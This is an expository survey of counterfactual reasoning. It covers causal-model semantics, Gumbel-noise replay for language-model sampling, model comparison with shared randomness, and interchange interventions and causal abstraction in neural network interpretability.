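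In their example, a video game has a rule that pressing key 3 makes a character jump, but nobody is pressing a key. Among the closest states in which someone presses key 3, one keeps the rule and the character jumps, while another drops the rule and the character stays standing. Neither is closer, so if someone had pressed key 3, the character might have jumped, but it is not true that it would have. The "would" claim becomes true if the antecedent also includes the condition that the rule stays the same. The loan question would get a similar answer, because a state can stay close by keeping either the savings rule or savings at 25. This analysis shows which assumption is missing, but the asker still has to supply it.

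Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues also prove that their logic can define an actual cause without mentioning interventions, and that this definition is equivalent to Halpern's interventionist one. Checking a counterfactual in this logic is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass start from the definition of a cause. In *Causality Without Causal Models*, A is a cause of B if three conditions hold:

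1. A and B are both true.
2. There is some true statement C such that if A had been false and C had still held, B would have been false.
3. A is minimal, in a sense that the definition makes precise.

In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. But Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, and if Suzy had not thrown and his rock had still not hit it, the bottle would have survived, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock did hit the bottle, so C cannot be the statement that it missed.

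The choice of C can also separate the ways one thing affects another. In an example from Halpern and Pass, gender affects a loan decision both through salary and through how reliable the lender thinks the applicant is. If C holds the lender's view of reliability at its actual value, the test isolates the effect through salary.

This definition works with any semantics for counterfactuals, including those that allow backtracking, and it gives the same results as the older definition when applied to the ranked worlds that match a causal model. It can also handle causes that contain "or" or "not", which the older definition could not. But when A is a compound statement such as "both switches are up", the chosen semantics determines what would have followed if A had been false, so the definition does not settle the dispute about "not both up".

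### Interpreting users' "what if" sentences

A system that answers users' questions about a loan has the easiest task when they give exact values. To answer "What if my income had been 45?", the system must decide what to assume about savings, but after that it makes no difference whether it uses a ranking or a causal model. If the user asks about an income of 45 or savings of 30, the system can answer for each separately, as most participants in the two-switches experiment seem to have done. This will not suit every sentence with "or", as the example of rain and snow shows.

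Negation needs more care, because software often simplifies logical expressions by replacing "not both A and B" with the equivalent "not A or not B". In the two-switches experiment, the same replacement raised the share of people who called the sentence true from 22 to 69 percent. A system that rewrites a user's question this way may answer a different question than the user asked. McHugh and Klochowicz's results give a similar reason not to swap one description for another just because each would bring the other about.

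Some questions have no good yes-or-no answer. If a user asks what would have happened had their income not been 40, the system could report the range of outcomes. When savings follow income, the score at income X is X + 2(0.5X + 5) = 2X + 10, so the classifier approves at an income of 45 or more and refuses below that. Nearly a third of participants answered "indeterminate" even for the simplest sentences about the switches, although the diagram showed the whole circuit. A system with a complete causal model may therefore still need to ask which changes the user has in mind.

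## What to hold fixed when a model's output is random

The loan classifier can give only one answer for a given set of inputs, but a chatbot that samples its words can give several. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to put their savings into shares (A) or a deposit account (B) and tells it to reply with one letter. It writes A. Would it still have written A if the user had mentioned being 70 years old?

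The actual prompt is x, and the prompt that mentions age is x*. Given x, the model assigns probability 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. Given x*, it assigns 0.3 to A and 0.7 to B. Whether x* would have led to the same output as x depends on how the program turns these probabilities into a choice.

One program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and divides that range among the tokens in proportion to their probabilities, starting with the likeliest. For x, A takes the range from 0 to 0.6, so an output of A means the number was below 0.6. For x*, B comes first and takes the range from 0 to 0.7. The same number would therefore have produced B, and the chance of A is 0. Another program adds random values, called Gumbel noise, to the tokens' scores and picks the highest. If the noise is kept the same for x*, the chance of A is 0.5. If the model instead runs again on x* with new randomness, the chance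 is 0.3.

| Chance of A for x* | If the model wrote A for x | If the model wrote B for x | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Gumbel noise | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Same random number, likeliest token first | 0 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| Fresh run | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

All three methods produce A 60 percent of the time for x and 30 percent of the time for x*, so recording the model's answers to single prompts cannot distinguish them. They differ only in how they pair the answers to the two prompts. The model cannot write A for both prompts more often than it writes A for x*, so the chance of A in the first column cannot exceed 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or 0.5. The two methods that reuse randomness therefore give the highest and lowest possible answers.

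### The Gumbel-max construction

The Gumbel distribution gives a value below u with probability exp(−exp(−u)). In the Gumbel-max construction, the program draws a separate value U from this distribution for every token t and picks the token with the highest total:

log P(t) + U(t).

This reproduces the model's probabilities exactly. It also turns the random choice into a structural equation with the noise values as background variables.

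With two letters, only A's noise minus B's matters, and this difference exceeds c with probability 1/(1 + eᶜ). The model writes A for x when the difference exceeds log(0.4/0.6), or about −0.41, which happens with probability 0.6. It writes A for x* when the difference exceeds log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, which happens with probability 0.3. Every difference that gives A for x* also gives A for x, so half of the cases that produced the actual A for x would also produce A for x*.

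Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, introduced this construction to help doctors review learned treatment policies by asking what would have happened to particular patients under them. They found that using a single random number for both treatments could give strange answers. In their example, four outcomes have probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 under the actual treatment, and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under the alternative. The patient had outcome 2. If the range from 0 to 1 is divided among the outcomes in numerical order, the same random number gives outcome 3 under the alternative, even though the alternative makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. If outcomes 3 and 4 swap places in the order, the answer becomes outcome 4, and no data could show which order is right.

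### Counterfactual stability

To exclude the odd answer, Oberst and Sontag propose a requirement called counterfactual stability. If the actual output was y, the output for x* can be a different y′ only if

P(y′ | x*) / P(y′ | x) > P(y | x*) / P(y | x).

For the patient, the ratio is 1 for outcome 2, about 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4, so the outcome can change only to 4. Gumbel noise always meets the requirement.

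With two outputs, stability allows only one answer. If the model wrote B for x, it must also write B for x*, because B's ratio is 1.75 and A's is 0.5. The 30 percent of runs that give A for x* must therefore be among the 60 percent that give A for x, so a run that gives A for x has a 0.5 chance of giving A for x*. With three or more outputs, many samplers are stable, and they can give different answers. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) uses Gumbel noise for text and cites Haugh and Singal's argument that stability suits only some applications and sometimes permits the answers it was meant to exclude.

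Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues agree in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (2024) that a model's probabilities do not determine its counterfactuals. They justify Gumbel noise by citing the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who in 1927 described choice as adding a random amount to each option's value and picking the option with the highest total. If the random amounts are independent and the resulting choices have to match a language model's probabilities, the noise must follow a Gumbel distribution. But this argument depends on Thurstone's account of choice, and Ravfogel and colleagues describe their use of that account as an appeal to precedent. The argument provides no evidence about how any particular program picks its tokens.

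### Replaying the noise through a whole text

Chatzi and colleagues apply the method to longer replies. In their illustration, a model's reply gives its favourite colour as blue, the colour of the sea. To find what the rest of the reply would have been with "purple" instead, they change that word, keep everything before it, and generate the rest with the noise from the original run. The new reply mentions the colour of lavender. With fresh noise, the rest of the reply is instead a thank-you and a question about the user's favourite colour. To save memory, the program stores the state of the random number generator at each step and recreates the noise when needed.

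When nobody stored the noise, hindsight sampling can recover values that fit the text. For the letter A, it works as follows:

1. Draw the winning total from a Gumbel distribution. This distribution is the same whichever token won.
2. Subtract log 0.6 to get A's noise.
3. Draw B's noise from a Gumbel distribution cut off at the point where B would have won.
4. Add both noise values to the log probabilities for x* and pick the higher total.

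Repeating these steps many times gives A in half the cases. Ravfogel and colleagues use the technique mainly to study edits to a network's internals, and find that these edits have unintended side effects.

Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B-Instruct write a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island but loses its treasure and ends up alone. They then renamed her Maeve in the first sentence and had the model regenerate the rest. The story diverged after a few tokens when they used fresh noise, but with the original noise it stayed the same until Maeve reached the island, where she wished for her lost love and got him back.

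This does not show that the model gives people called Maeve happier endings, because stability applies to one token at a time and the stored noise belongs to a position in the text. Once the stories differ by a word, the noise that helped choose "gold" in one may apply in the middle of a different sentence in the other. A larger test supports the weaker claim that replaying the noise keeps texts similar. Chatzi and colleagues took two models' replies to 2,000 questions, replaced random words, and regenerated what followed. The new text was closer to the original when they reused the old noise than when they used new noise.

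The researchers also used replay to look for bias. Llama generated 114 people for a fictional census, and the researchers changed each person's sex and regenerated the later details with the same noise. Most men would have had the same or a lower income if they had been women, and most women the same or a higher income if they had been men, even though the two groups had identical median incomes in the original data. With enough runs, fresh noise should give essentially the same average change in income. But the share of people whose income "would have stayed the same" depends on reusing the noise.

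### Comparing models on equal luck

Replay can also change the model while holding the prompt and noise fixed. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) do this by treating the choice of model as a variable in the causal model and intervening on it. In practice, this means running each model with the same random seed. PyTorch's default sampler already uses the Gumbel-max construction.

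Suppose one model answers a test question correctly with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.7. With separate noise, the difference between their scores on a single run has a variance of 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45. With shared noise, the second model is right whenever the first is, so their scores differ 10 percent of the time and the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The average difference is 0.1 either way, so estimating it equally well takes a fifth as many runs with shared noise.

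The saving in samples depends on the models tending to succeed and fail together under the same noise. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that they do for one-token answers if there are only two possible answers or the models are similar enough. On tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, sharing noise reduced the number of samples needed by up to 75 percent.

When a judge picks the better of two replies, sharing noise can change the result as well as the amount of sampling needed. Two identical models with separate noise will each win some of the time, but with shared noise they always give the same reply and tie. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that with more than two models, the two methods can produce different rankings even with unlimited data. They suggest that a model's advantage in existing rankings may partly come from randomness in how the replies were generated.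 Another view is that the two rankings measure different things. Shared noise compares how two models reply given the same noise, while separate noise shows how often a user who gets one reply from each would prefer the first model's.

### Rewriting a student's work

In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) use replay to show students an improved version of their own writing. Their system first recovers noise that would have made a language model write the student's text. It then prompts the model for a version that deserves a particular score, and reuses the noise so that the new version stays close to the original.

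Similarity ranged from 0 to 1. Validity measured how well the requested scores agreed with those from an automated grader, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The model had already been trained to write for particular scores, so comparing results with and without replay isolates the noise's effect.

| | Similarity | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| School summaries, without replay | 0.324 | 0.688 |
| School summaries, with replay | 0.391 | 0.668 |
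| University essays, without replay | 0.224 | 0.608 |
| University essays, with replay | 0.477 | 0.404 |

Replay made the texts more similar in both cases, but it sharply reduced validity for the essays. Four experienced teachers also compared the system's summaries with those of a model simply told to make minimal edits. When they saw a difference in similarity, they chose the replayed version as closer to the student's text 62 percent of the time. They did not find it significantly more useful overall.

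These rewrites are not what the student would have written, since no language model produced the original. McNichols and colleagues say that their results are counterfactuals only for the model that stands in for the student. The system also multiplies the noise by 0.1 or 0.05, which has the same effect as keeping the full noise and lowering the temperature to that value. The rewrite therefore comes from a different temperature as well as a different prompt. This would matter to someone asking what the model would have written, but not to a teacher who wants a helpful example.

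### The re-run semantics

Beckers argues that no noise should carry over to the counterfactual. He represents a language model as a nondeterministic causal model, in which a variable's causes may determine only the probabilities of its values. Each token is random given the text before it, and no background variable determines which token appears.

Such a model still needs a rule for using what actually happened. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) gives one, called "actualized refinement". A variable keeps its actual value if all its causes keep theirs, but if any cause changes, the variable can take any value the original model allows given the new values of its causes. As on the interventional view, the person who declined to bet on heads would have won if they had bet, because the toss keeps its result.

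In a language model, however, every token depends on the whole prompt. A different prompt changes the causes of every token, so nothing about the actual reply carries over. Beckers proves that for any x* different from x,

P*(Y* = y* | Y = y, X = x, X* = x*) = P(Y = y* | X = x*).

The left side is the probability that the model would have written y*, given what it actually wrote, and the right side is the probability that it writes y* when given x*. In the savings example, both are 0.3 for the letter A. The same rule applies to the colour example, because changing "blue" to "purple" alters a cause of every later word. The model then generates the rest of the reply afresh, and Chatzi and colleagues count this as the result of an intervention but not as a counterfactual.

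Beckers accepts that computers produce "random" numbers by deterministic rules. Suppose a program uses the time to start its random number generator, and someone ran it on Tuesday. If the generator's details count, the answer to "What would it most likely have written if the prompt had been x*?" can change when we add "and it had been Wednesday" to the condition. Beckers thinks the day is irrelevant to what people want to know about a language model. He therefore treats the model's probabilities as basic, as computer scientists commonly do when defining the meaning of programs that use randomness.

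He also objects that Chatzi's and Ravfogel's teams fit neither description. They include the sampler in the causal model, yet assume that someone can swap it for another without changing the language model. This objection is weaker when the program already uses PyTorch's default sampler, because replay then shows what that program would have done from the same generator state. The Tuesday example still applies, since a different state would have given a different answer.

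The re-run semantics also has an odd consequence. Suppose a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000, each equally likely, and writes 417. Would it still have written 417 if the prompt had contained an extra space that left the probabilities unchanged? The re-run semantics gives this a chance of one in a thousand, while counterfactual stability makes it certain. Beckers uses a uniform distribution like this one to show how much stability adds to the model's probabilities. But many people would expect the number to stay the same if the probabilities do.

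### Stability without hidden noise

According to Beckers, counterfactual answers can be stable without Gumbel noise. His method uses a selection function, which lists the outputs allowed given the actual output and the two prompts. The counterfactual probabilities are the model's ordinary probabilities for the counterfactual prompt x*, restricted to that list and rescaled to add up to 1. Allowing every output gives the re-run semantics, while allowing only stable changes gives a stable semantics that works with any sampler.

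Beckers compares the methods on a model with outputs 0, 1 and 2. Their probabilities are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 for the actual input x, and 0.4, 0 and 0.6 for the counterfactual input x*. The model gave output 1, which is impossible for x*, so the stability requirement permits both 0 and 2. Beckers's semantics gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, with or without that requirement. Replaying the Gumbel noise gives 0.35 and 0.65. Beckers argues that nothing in the observation justifies this extra preference for output 2.

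The preference makes more sense alongside the answers for the other outputs the model might have given. The table shows the chance of output 0 for x*.

| Actual output for x | Gumbel noise | Re-run | Stable selection function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Average, weighted by how often each occurs | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.28 |

Gumbel noise makes output 0 more likely after an actual 0 and less likely otherwise, so the overall frequency stays at 0.4, the rate at which the model gives output 0 to x*. The stable selection function doesn't compensate in this way, and its answers average 0.28. Beckers describes selection functions as a way of adding a bias, and this one does bias the average. Replayed noise is better for comparing average scores because it keeps the averages right.

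### Pearl and Dawid on hidden determinism

The disagreement about language models is part of an older dispute between Pearl and the statistician Philip Dawid. Pearl holds that probabilities in a causal model reflect ignorance. If an outcome seems random given its known causes, he adds a hidden "response variable" that records how this particular case would respond to each possible cause. The outcome is then certain, so counterfactuals about it have definite answers even if nobody can discover them. Dawid argued in 2000 that in many cases no such variable exists in the world, and that counterfactuals are then meaningless.

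Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, agrees with Dawid that hidden determinism is an unjustified assumption, and with Pearl that counterfactuals can have a general semantics that also covers chancy systems.

His argument against Pearl does not depend on quantum physics. Suppose a system has exactly three states, 1, 2 and 3, with no finer detail, and its output equals its state. A researcher records only whether the state is 1. When it isn't, the output may be 2 or 3, so it is random given the record. To remove the randomness, Pearl would add a variable W that determines whether the output is 2 or 3. But the variables in a causal model must be able to vary separately, so W would need at least two possible values even when the state is 1. Those values would have to distinguish versions of state 1, which has only one version. The randomness therefore comes from the choice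 of description, even though the system is deterministic.

An obvious reply is that the researcher should have recorded the state itself. Beckers answers that nobody has a criterion for choosing variables that doesn't already assume the result. This is reasonable for concepts such as inflation or civil war, which have no agreed translation into finer detail. It does not help much with a chatbot, because the hidden variable there is the state of the random number generator, which an engineer can set separately from the prompt. The case for the re-run semantics therefore depends on Beckers's other claim, that the generator is an implementation detail and not part of what people mean by the model.

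Beckers replaces response variables with a separate random outcome for each combination of causes, and makes these outcomes independent. Knowing the letter the chatbot would write for x then doesn't help predict the letter it would write for x*. Dawid had suggested this kind of independence for cases where all the relevant causes are known. Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil assume it in an example about Russian roulette, where a person spins and fires either a six-chamber or a seven-chamber gun, each with one bullet. On this assumption, someone who survives the six-chamber gun would have survived the other with a probability of 6/7. Beckers proves that his new semantics agrees with his earlier one, and with another by Sainyam Galhotra and Joseph Halpern, for most common questions. All of this requires a model that includes every relevant cause, which is easier to achieve for computer programs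 than for people.

### When some causes are hidden

In *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Watson and Beckers (2026) consider the case where that condition fails. In the earlier example of a budgeting course, half of the participants who took the course got a loan, and so did half of those who didn't. If chance remains after accounting for every cause, and nothing hidden distinguishes the participants, then someone who didn't take the course and was refused a loan would have had a probability of exactly 0.5 of getting one if they had taken it.

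If people differ in hidden ways, the probability could still be anything from 0 to 1. Watson and Beckers prove that, without further assumptions, nondeterministic models allow the same range as Pearl's deterministic ones, so giving up hidden determinism does not by itself reduce this uncertainty.

A model with random outcomes makes some new assumptions possible, such as that no hidden factor ever makes an outcome certain. Suppose each person's chance of a loan is always between 10 and 90 percent, with or without the course. For the refused person, the probability then lies between 0.18 and 0.82. A deterministic model can't include this assumption, because once all its causes are fixed, every outcome has probability 0 or 1. Data can sometimes show that the assumption is false, but someone still has to justify the figures of 10 and 90 percent.

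### Matching the answer to the purpose

Replay helps with comparisons because it removes differences due to luck. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that replay always raises the probability of the token the model wrote. In the savings example, it raises the chance of A from 0.3 to 0.5. This is an advantage if an editor wants to change one word and keep the rest of a text as similar as possible.

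Replaying the noise is a disadvantage when the aim is to explain an output, because an auditor is then looking for a small change to the prompt that would have altered the reply. Suppose the auditor accepts a change as an explanation if the probability that it would have altered the reply is at least 0.6. Mentioning the user's age passes on a fresh run, where the chance of the altered reply, B, is 0.7, but fails with replayed noise, where it is 0.5. For explanations, Beckers proposes a selection function that would allow only replies that differ enough from the actual one, given the size of the change to the prompt, and are at least as probable under the new prompt as the actual reply was under the old one. Beckers does not test the function in that work.

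A user deciding whether to mention their age next time also needs the fresh-run figure of 0.7, because the next run will use new noise. Anyone who can prompt the model can estimate this figure. Exact replay requires control of the sampler and the noise, which users of most commercial models do not have.

The choice is harder when someone wants to know about one past reply, perhaps because they followed the advice and lost money. If the state of the random number generator was recorded, an engineer can work out exactly what the same program would have written for x* from that state. Without that record, it still follows from the probabilities alone that the chance that mentioning age would have changed the recommendation from shares to a deposit account was at least 0.5, however the sampler works.

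## Counterfactuals about a network's internal states

A language model's network computes a probability for every token deterministically, and random sampling happens only afterward. A researcher with access to the network can stop the computation partway, change a number and let it continue. The researcher can then ask directly what the model would have output if one of its internal states had been different.

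A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called its activations. When researchers change an activation, they usually take the new value from another run, because an arbitrary value would be hard to interpret. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs, copy some activations from the second run into the first, and read the output. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats activation patching as another name for an interchange intervention, which sets a variable to the value it would have had on a different input.

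### A network that adds three numbers

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that it first computes x + y, stores the result at some location, and then adds z. To test this, researchers run the network on (1, 2, 3) and replace the activations at that location with those from a run on (4, 5, 6). The output depends on what the location holds:

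| What the location holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the output | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| x | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| x + y | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 |
| The whole sum | 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 |

An output of 12 supports the hypothesis. If the numbers run from 0 to 9, there are a thousand inputs and a million ordered pairs to test. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the network's output matches the one the hypothesis predicts.

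If every pair matches, and the corresponding test for z succeeds too, the two-step sum is a causal abstraction of the network. This means that a simple causal model and a detailed one agree about the effects of matching interventions. Let L be the network, H the simple algorithm, τ a translation from the network's states to the algorithm's, and ω a translation from edits of the network to interventions on the algorithm. The requirement, for every edit i that ω covers, is

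τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H with intervention ω(i)).

Editing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the edit and then running the algorithm with it. In a constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm also has a separate group of network variables.

Real networks often fit an algorithm only partly. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers from 1 to 10. They could swap each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, swapping the sum of the first two numbers gave the predicted output for some pairs of inputs but not others, so "had the stored sum been 9" has no exact meaning in those layers that covers every input. Pîslar and colleagues suggest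 using different algorithms for different inputs, which makes the description more accurate but leaves the intermediate steps unexplained for some inputs.

A quantity may also be spread over several neurons, the units that each hold one activation. Suppose two neurons hold p + q and p − q. An input with p = 3 and q = 1 gives the activations (4, 2), and one with p = 5 and q = 2 gives (7, 3). Copying the first neuron's activation from the second run into the first gives (7, 2), which changes both quantities, to p = 4.5 and q = 2.5. To change only p, a researcher has to convert the activations to p and q, replace p = 3 with p = 5, and convert back, which gives (6, 4).

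*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which learns such a conversion by training it until the swaps produce the outputs expected from the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard's *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a network that received two pairs of objects and reported whether both pairs matched or both differed. Researchers could not find the expected algorithm in separate groups of neurons, but they found it after rotating the activations. More recently, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies interchange interventions to how the Llama language models do arithmetic.

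### Why networks suit interventions

The case for using interventions to answer counterfactual questions is stronger here than in the loan example. Researchers can repeat a network's original run exactly with a single number changed, but nobody can return to last year and raise the applicant's income. The change can be made with a line of code and plays the role of Lewis's small miracle. Once the input and parameters are fixed, the network also has no hidden background variables, whereas the lender may not know U. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that researchers can measure and change a network's variables "with perfect precision and accuracy", unlike those of the weather or an economy.

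Interventions also show whether the network uses the information at a location. A probe, a separate model trained to read information from activations, can succeed even when the information has no effect on the output. In the table above, intervening on such information would leave the output at 6.

Researchers can therefore make the antecedent exactly true and determine what the edited network does. But they usually want to know how the unedited network works, and this requires a further assumption about the states they create.

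### States that no input produces

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that patching often creates states outside the network's normal range. Suppose a layer has two activations, and the states from ordinary inputs fill a disc of radius r around zero. Combining the first activation of (r, 0) with the second activation of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, at distance r√2 from its centre. Enough combinations will produce a state outside the normal region unless that region is a box whose sides line up with the axes. Grant and colleagues also tested three common methods, including distributed alignment search, on real networks, and each produced states that differed measurably from natural ones.

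Such a state does no harm if the difference doesn't affect the rest of the network. Otherwise it can mislead, as Grant and colleagues show with a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. Four activations feed three units, each of which outputs zero unless its weighted total is positive. The network classifies an input as A if the three outputs add up to more than zero. One class A input activates the first unit and another activates the second, while two class B inputs activate none. A common edit adds the average difference between the classes to a class B state. For one of the class B inputs, the outputs then add up to 0.5, so the network classifies it as A, as the researcher hoped. But that total comes entirely from the third unit, which none of the four original inputs activates. For the other class B input, the same edit works through the first unit, as it does for a real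 class A input. The output alone doesn't show which unit produced the result.

An edit can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and an extra context value. After the edit, the network still answers A when the context value is low, but it answers C when the value is between 0.75 and 1, even though no natural state would lead to C in that range. A test with only low context values would miss the switch to C.

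*reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score replies, records the mean and spread of each component's normal activations and flags a patched state more than two standard units from that mean. It classes a flagged state as harmful if the patch changes the result by at least a tenth of the original difference. This is a reasonable screen, but a patch with a small effect on one prompt may have a larger effect on another.

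Another remedy is to train the edits to stay close to natural states. For each edit, Grant and colleagues average natural states that have the intended values and penalise distance from that average. On artificial data, this reduced a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while interchange intervention accuracy stayed above 99 percent. It also reduced divergence in a language model with 7 billion parameters without lowering accuracy. Grant and colleagues warn that hidden pathways may remain. An average of natural states is not always natural. In the small network above, the average of the two class A states scores zero, so the network would not put it in class A.

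### When any algorithm fits

A second problem concerns the translation between network and algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on how complicated the translation may be, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
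- Different inputs produce different states at every layer.
- At every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption means that each state identifies its input, and the third means that some state will produce any output the algorithm requires. A sufficiently complicated translation can exploit both, regardless of the steps the network actually takes.

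The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". Only the larger models learned the task. The proposed algorithm works out the order of the names and then picks one. With flexible, non-linear translations, the algorithm perfectly matched models of every size before training, when their parameters were still random. Linear translations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

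Geiger, Harding and Icard connect this result to an old argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any physical system implements almost any computation if any mapping is allowed. Geiger and colleagues accept this conclusion for a minimal sense of "implements", since a researcher can use even a contrived translation to control the network. But they argue that a good explanation must also predict what happens on new inputs. For example, if a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by a general method, the same method should work for arrows.

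They add that Sutter's team could not learn the contrived translations in practice, but this is true of only one of the algorithms in the main experiments. The others gave high accuracy, even on test cases not used in training. A stricter test supports the reply better, because the translations failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training.

Allowing only linear translations avoids the theorem, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three partial safeguards: giving each variable its own part of the system, penalising translations that hide causal influences, and changing several variables at once. None fully excludes contrived translations. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement under matching interventions does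 not show where in the network a variable is.

A counterfactual such as "had the stored sum been 9" is incomplete without a translation between its words and the network's internal states, because the same words may correspond to different edits under different translations.

### Which edit counts as the intervention

Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, find the same gap in causal models generally. They imagine a conversation in which Sofia, who is sure that A causes B, predicts that A will keep its usual distribution if Omar sets B to 5. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A changes too. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well, and asks him to try again without disturbing it. When he succeeds, she says her prediction was right. But she counts an action as a test only if it leaves A undisturbed, so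 every test will confirm her prediction, even if B really causes A.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this circularity follows from four rules that each look reasonable:

1. If an action has exactly the effects that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
2. An action cannot count as two interventions with different predicted effects.
3. Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
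4. An action that creates new dependencies between the variables does not count as an intervention.

Under these rules, every causal model that fits the ordinary data also passes every experiment. To avoid this, researchers have to drop at least one rule. For instance, they could drop the first and count only actions that make a variable independent of its causes. Jørgensen and colleagues show that data can then refute a model of total cholesterol and heart disease, where total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds that an action might change separately.

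Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it stores the sum of the first two. Overwriting an activation is a well-defined action, but setting the stored sum to 9 is not until someone specifies which overwrites count as doing so. Under the hypothesis, runs on (4, 5, 6) and (2, 7, 1) both provide a state with a sum of 9, and copying either state into a run on (1, 2, 3) should give 12. If one gives 14, a researcher could conclude that the hypothesis is wrong or that the edit changed something besides the sum, but if researchers always choose the second explanation, no result can refute the hypothesis.

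Distributed alignment search carries a similar risk because it selects edits that produce the predicted outputs, so success on the training pairs is weak evidence for the translation. Researchers have to settle on a translation before testing it, preferably on inputs of a different kind, as Sutter's team did with new names.

### Side effects of editing a language model

People also edit networks to change how they behave, but an edit may change other things too. Ravfogel and colleagues tested for such side effects in GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b by generating text from the edited model with the original sampling noise. Without an edit, this procedure returns the original sentence, so any difference comes from the edit.

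They studied three kinds of change. Steering adjusts activations while the model runs, and they used it to encourage honesty and to change how the model represents gender. MEMIT, a knowledge-editing method, changes parameters to replace a fact. They used it to make the model place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris and koalas in New Zealand instead of Australia. Instruction tuning trains the model further on examples of following instructions.

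For each change, the original model completed 500 sentences from the first five words of random Wikipedia sentences. Few of these related to the edit, so a precise edit should have barely changed them. MEMIT came closest, with an edit distance of 10 to 15 percent, which is roughly the share of the text that differed. Steering and instruction tuning altered the text more. In one completion, instruction tuning changed Richard Joseph Grosh's birthday and replaced one false career with another. Each word a model generates affects the words after it, so small changes accumulate, and these distances reflect the length of the text as well as the size of the edit.

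Ravfogel and colleagues then looked at 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris. After the edit, only 54.6 percent of the new versions placed it in Rome, and the rest kept it in Paris. Other details changed too. In one sentence, the museum's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre in 1308 to Pope Hadrian in 1108.

They count such changes against the edit, since an ideal edit would alter only the location. This assumes that the other facts should be held fixed, which is disputed. A Louvre in Rome would probably have had a different founder, just as an applicant with a higher income would probably have had higher savings. The changes to unrelated Wikipedia sentences are clearer evidence of side effects, because moving the Louvre would not explain them.

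### Which input would have produced the state

To evaluate a backtracking counterfactual, we leave the network unchanged and find which input would have produced the state. This can give a different answer from intervening on the state, even for simple addition. Suppose a network computes x + y + z, and the location that stores x + y also weakly encodes z, but later layers don't use that extra information. Copying the location's state from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3) gives 12. But an input produces exactly that state only if its first two numbers add up to 9 and its third is 6, so the backtracking answer is 15. If the antecedent specifies only that the stored sum was 9, any of the ten pairs of digits from (0, 9) to (9, 0) satisfies it, and keeping z at 3 gives 12 under both approaches.

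Backtracking gives no answer when no input would have produced the state. In Grant's small network, for example, none of the four inputs activates the third unit. An intervention still gives an answer, but it describes behaviour that none of those inputs causes.

An engineer who plans to steer a model in use needs the interventional answer, even if the edited state is unnatural, because the edit will create that state. A safety team whose monitor has flagged an unusual activation may want the backtracking answer, because the team needs to know what kinds of prompt produce such activations. Someone explaining how the unedited model reached its output needs to intervene to find out which states matter, and also needs evidence that ordinary inputs produce states like those the intervention created.

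## Counterfactuals about training data

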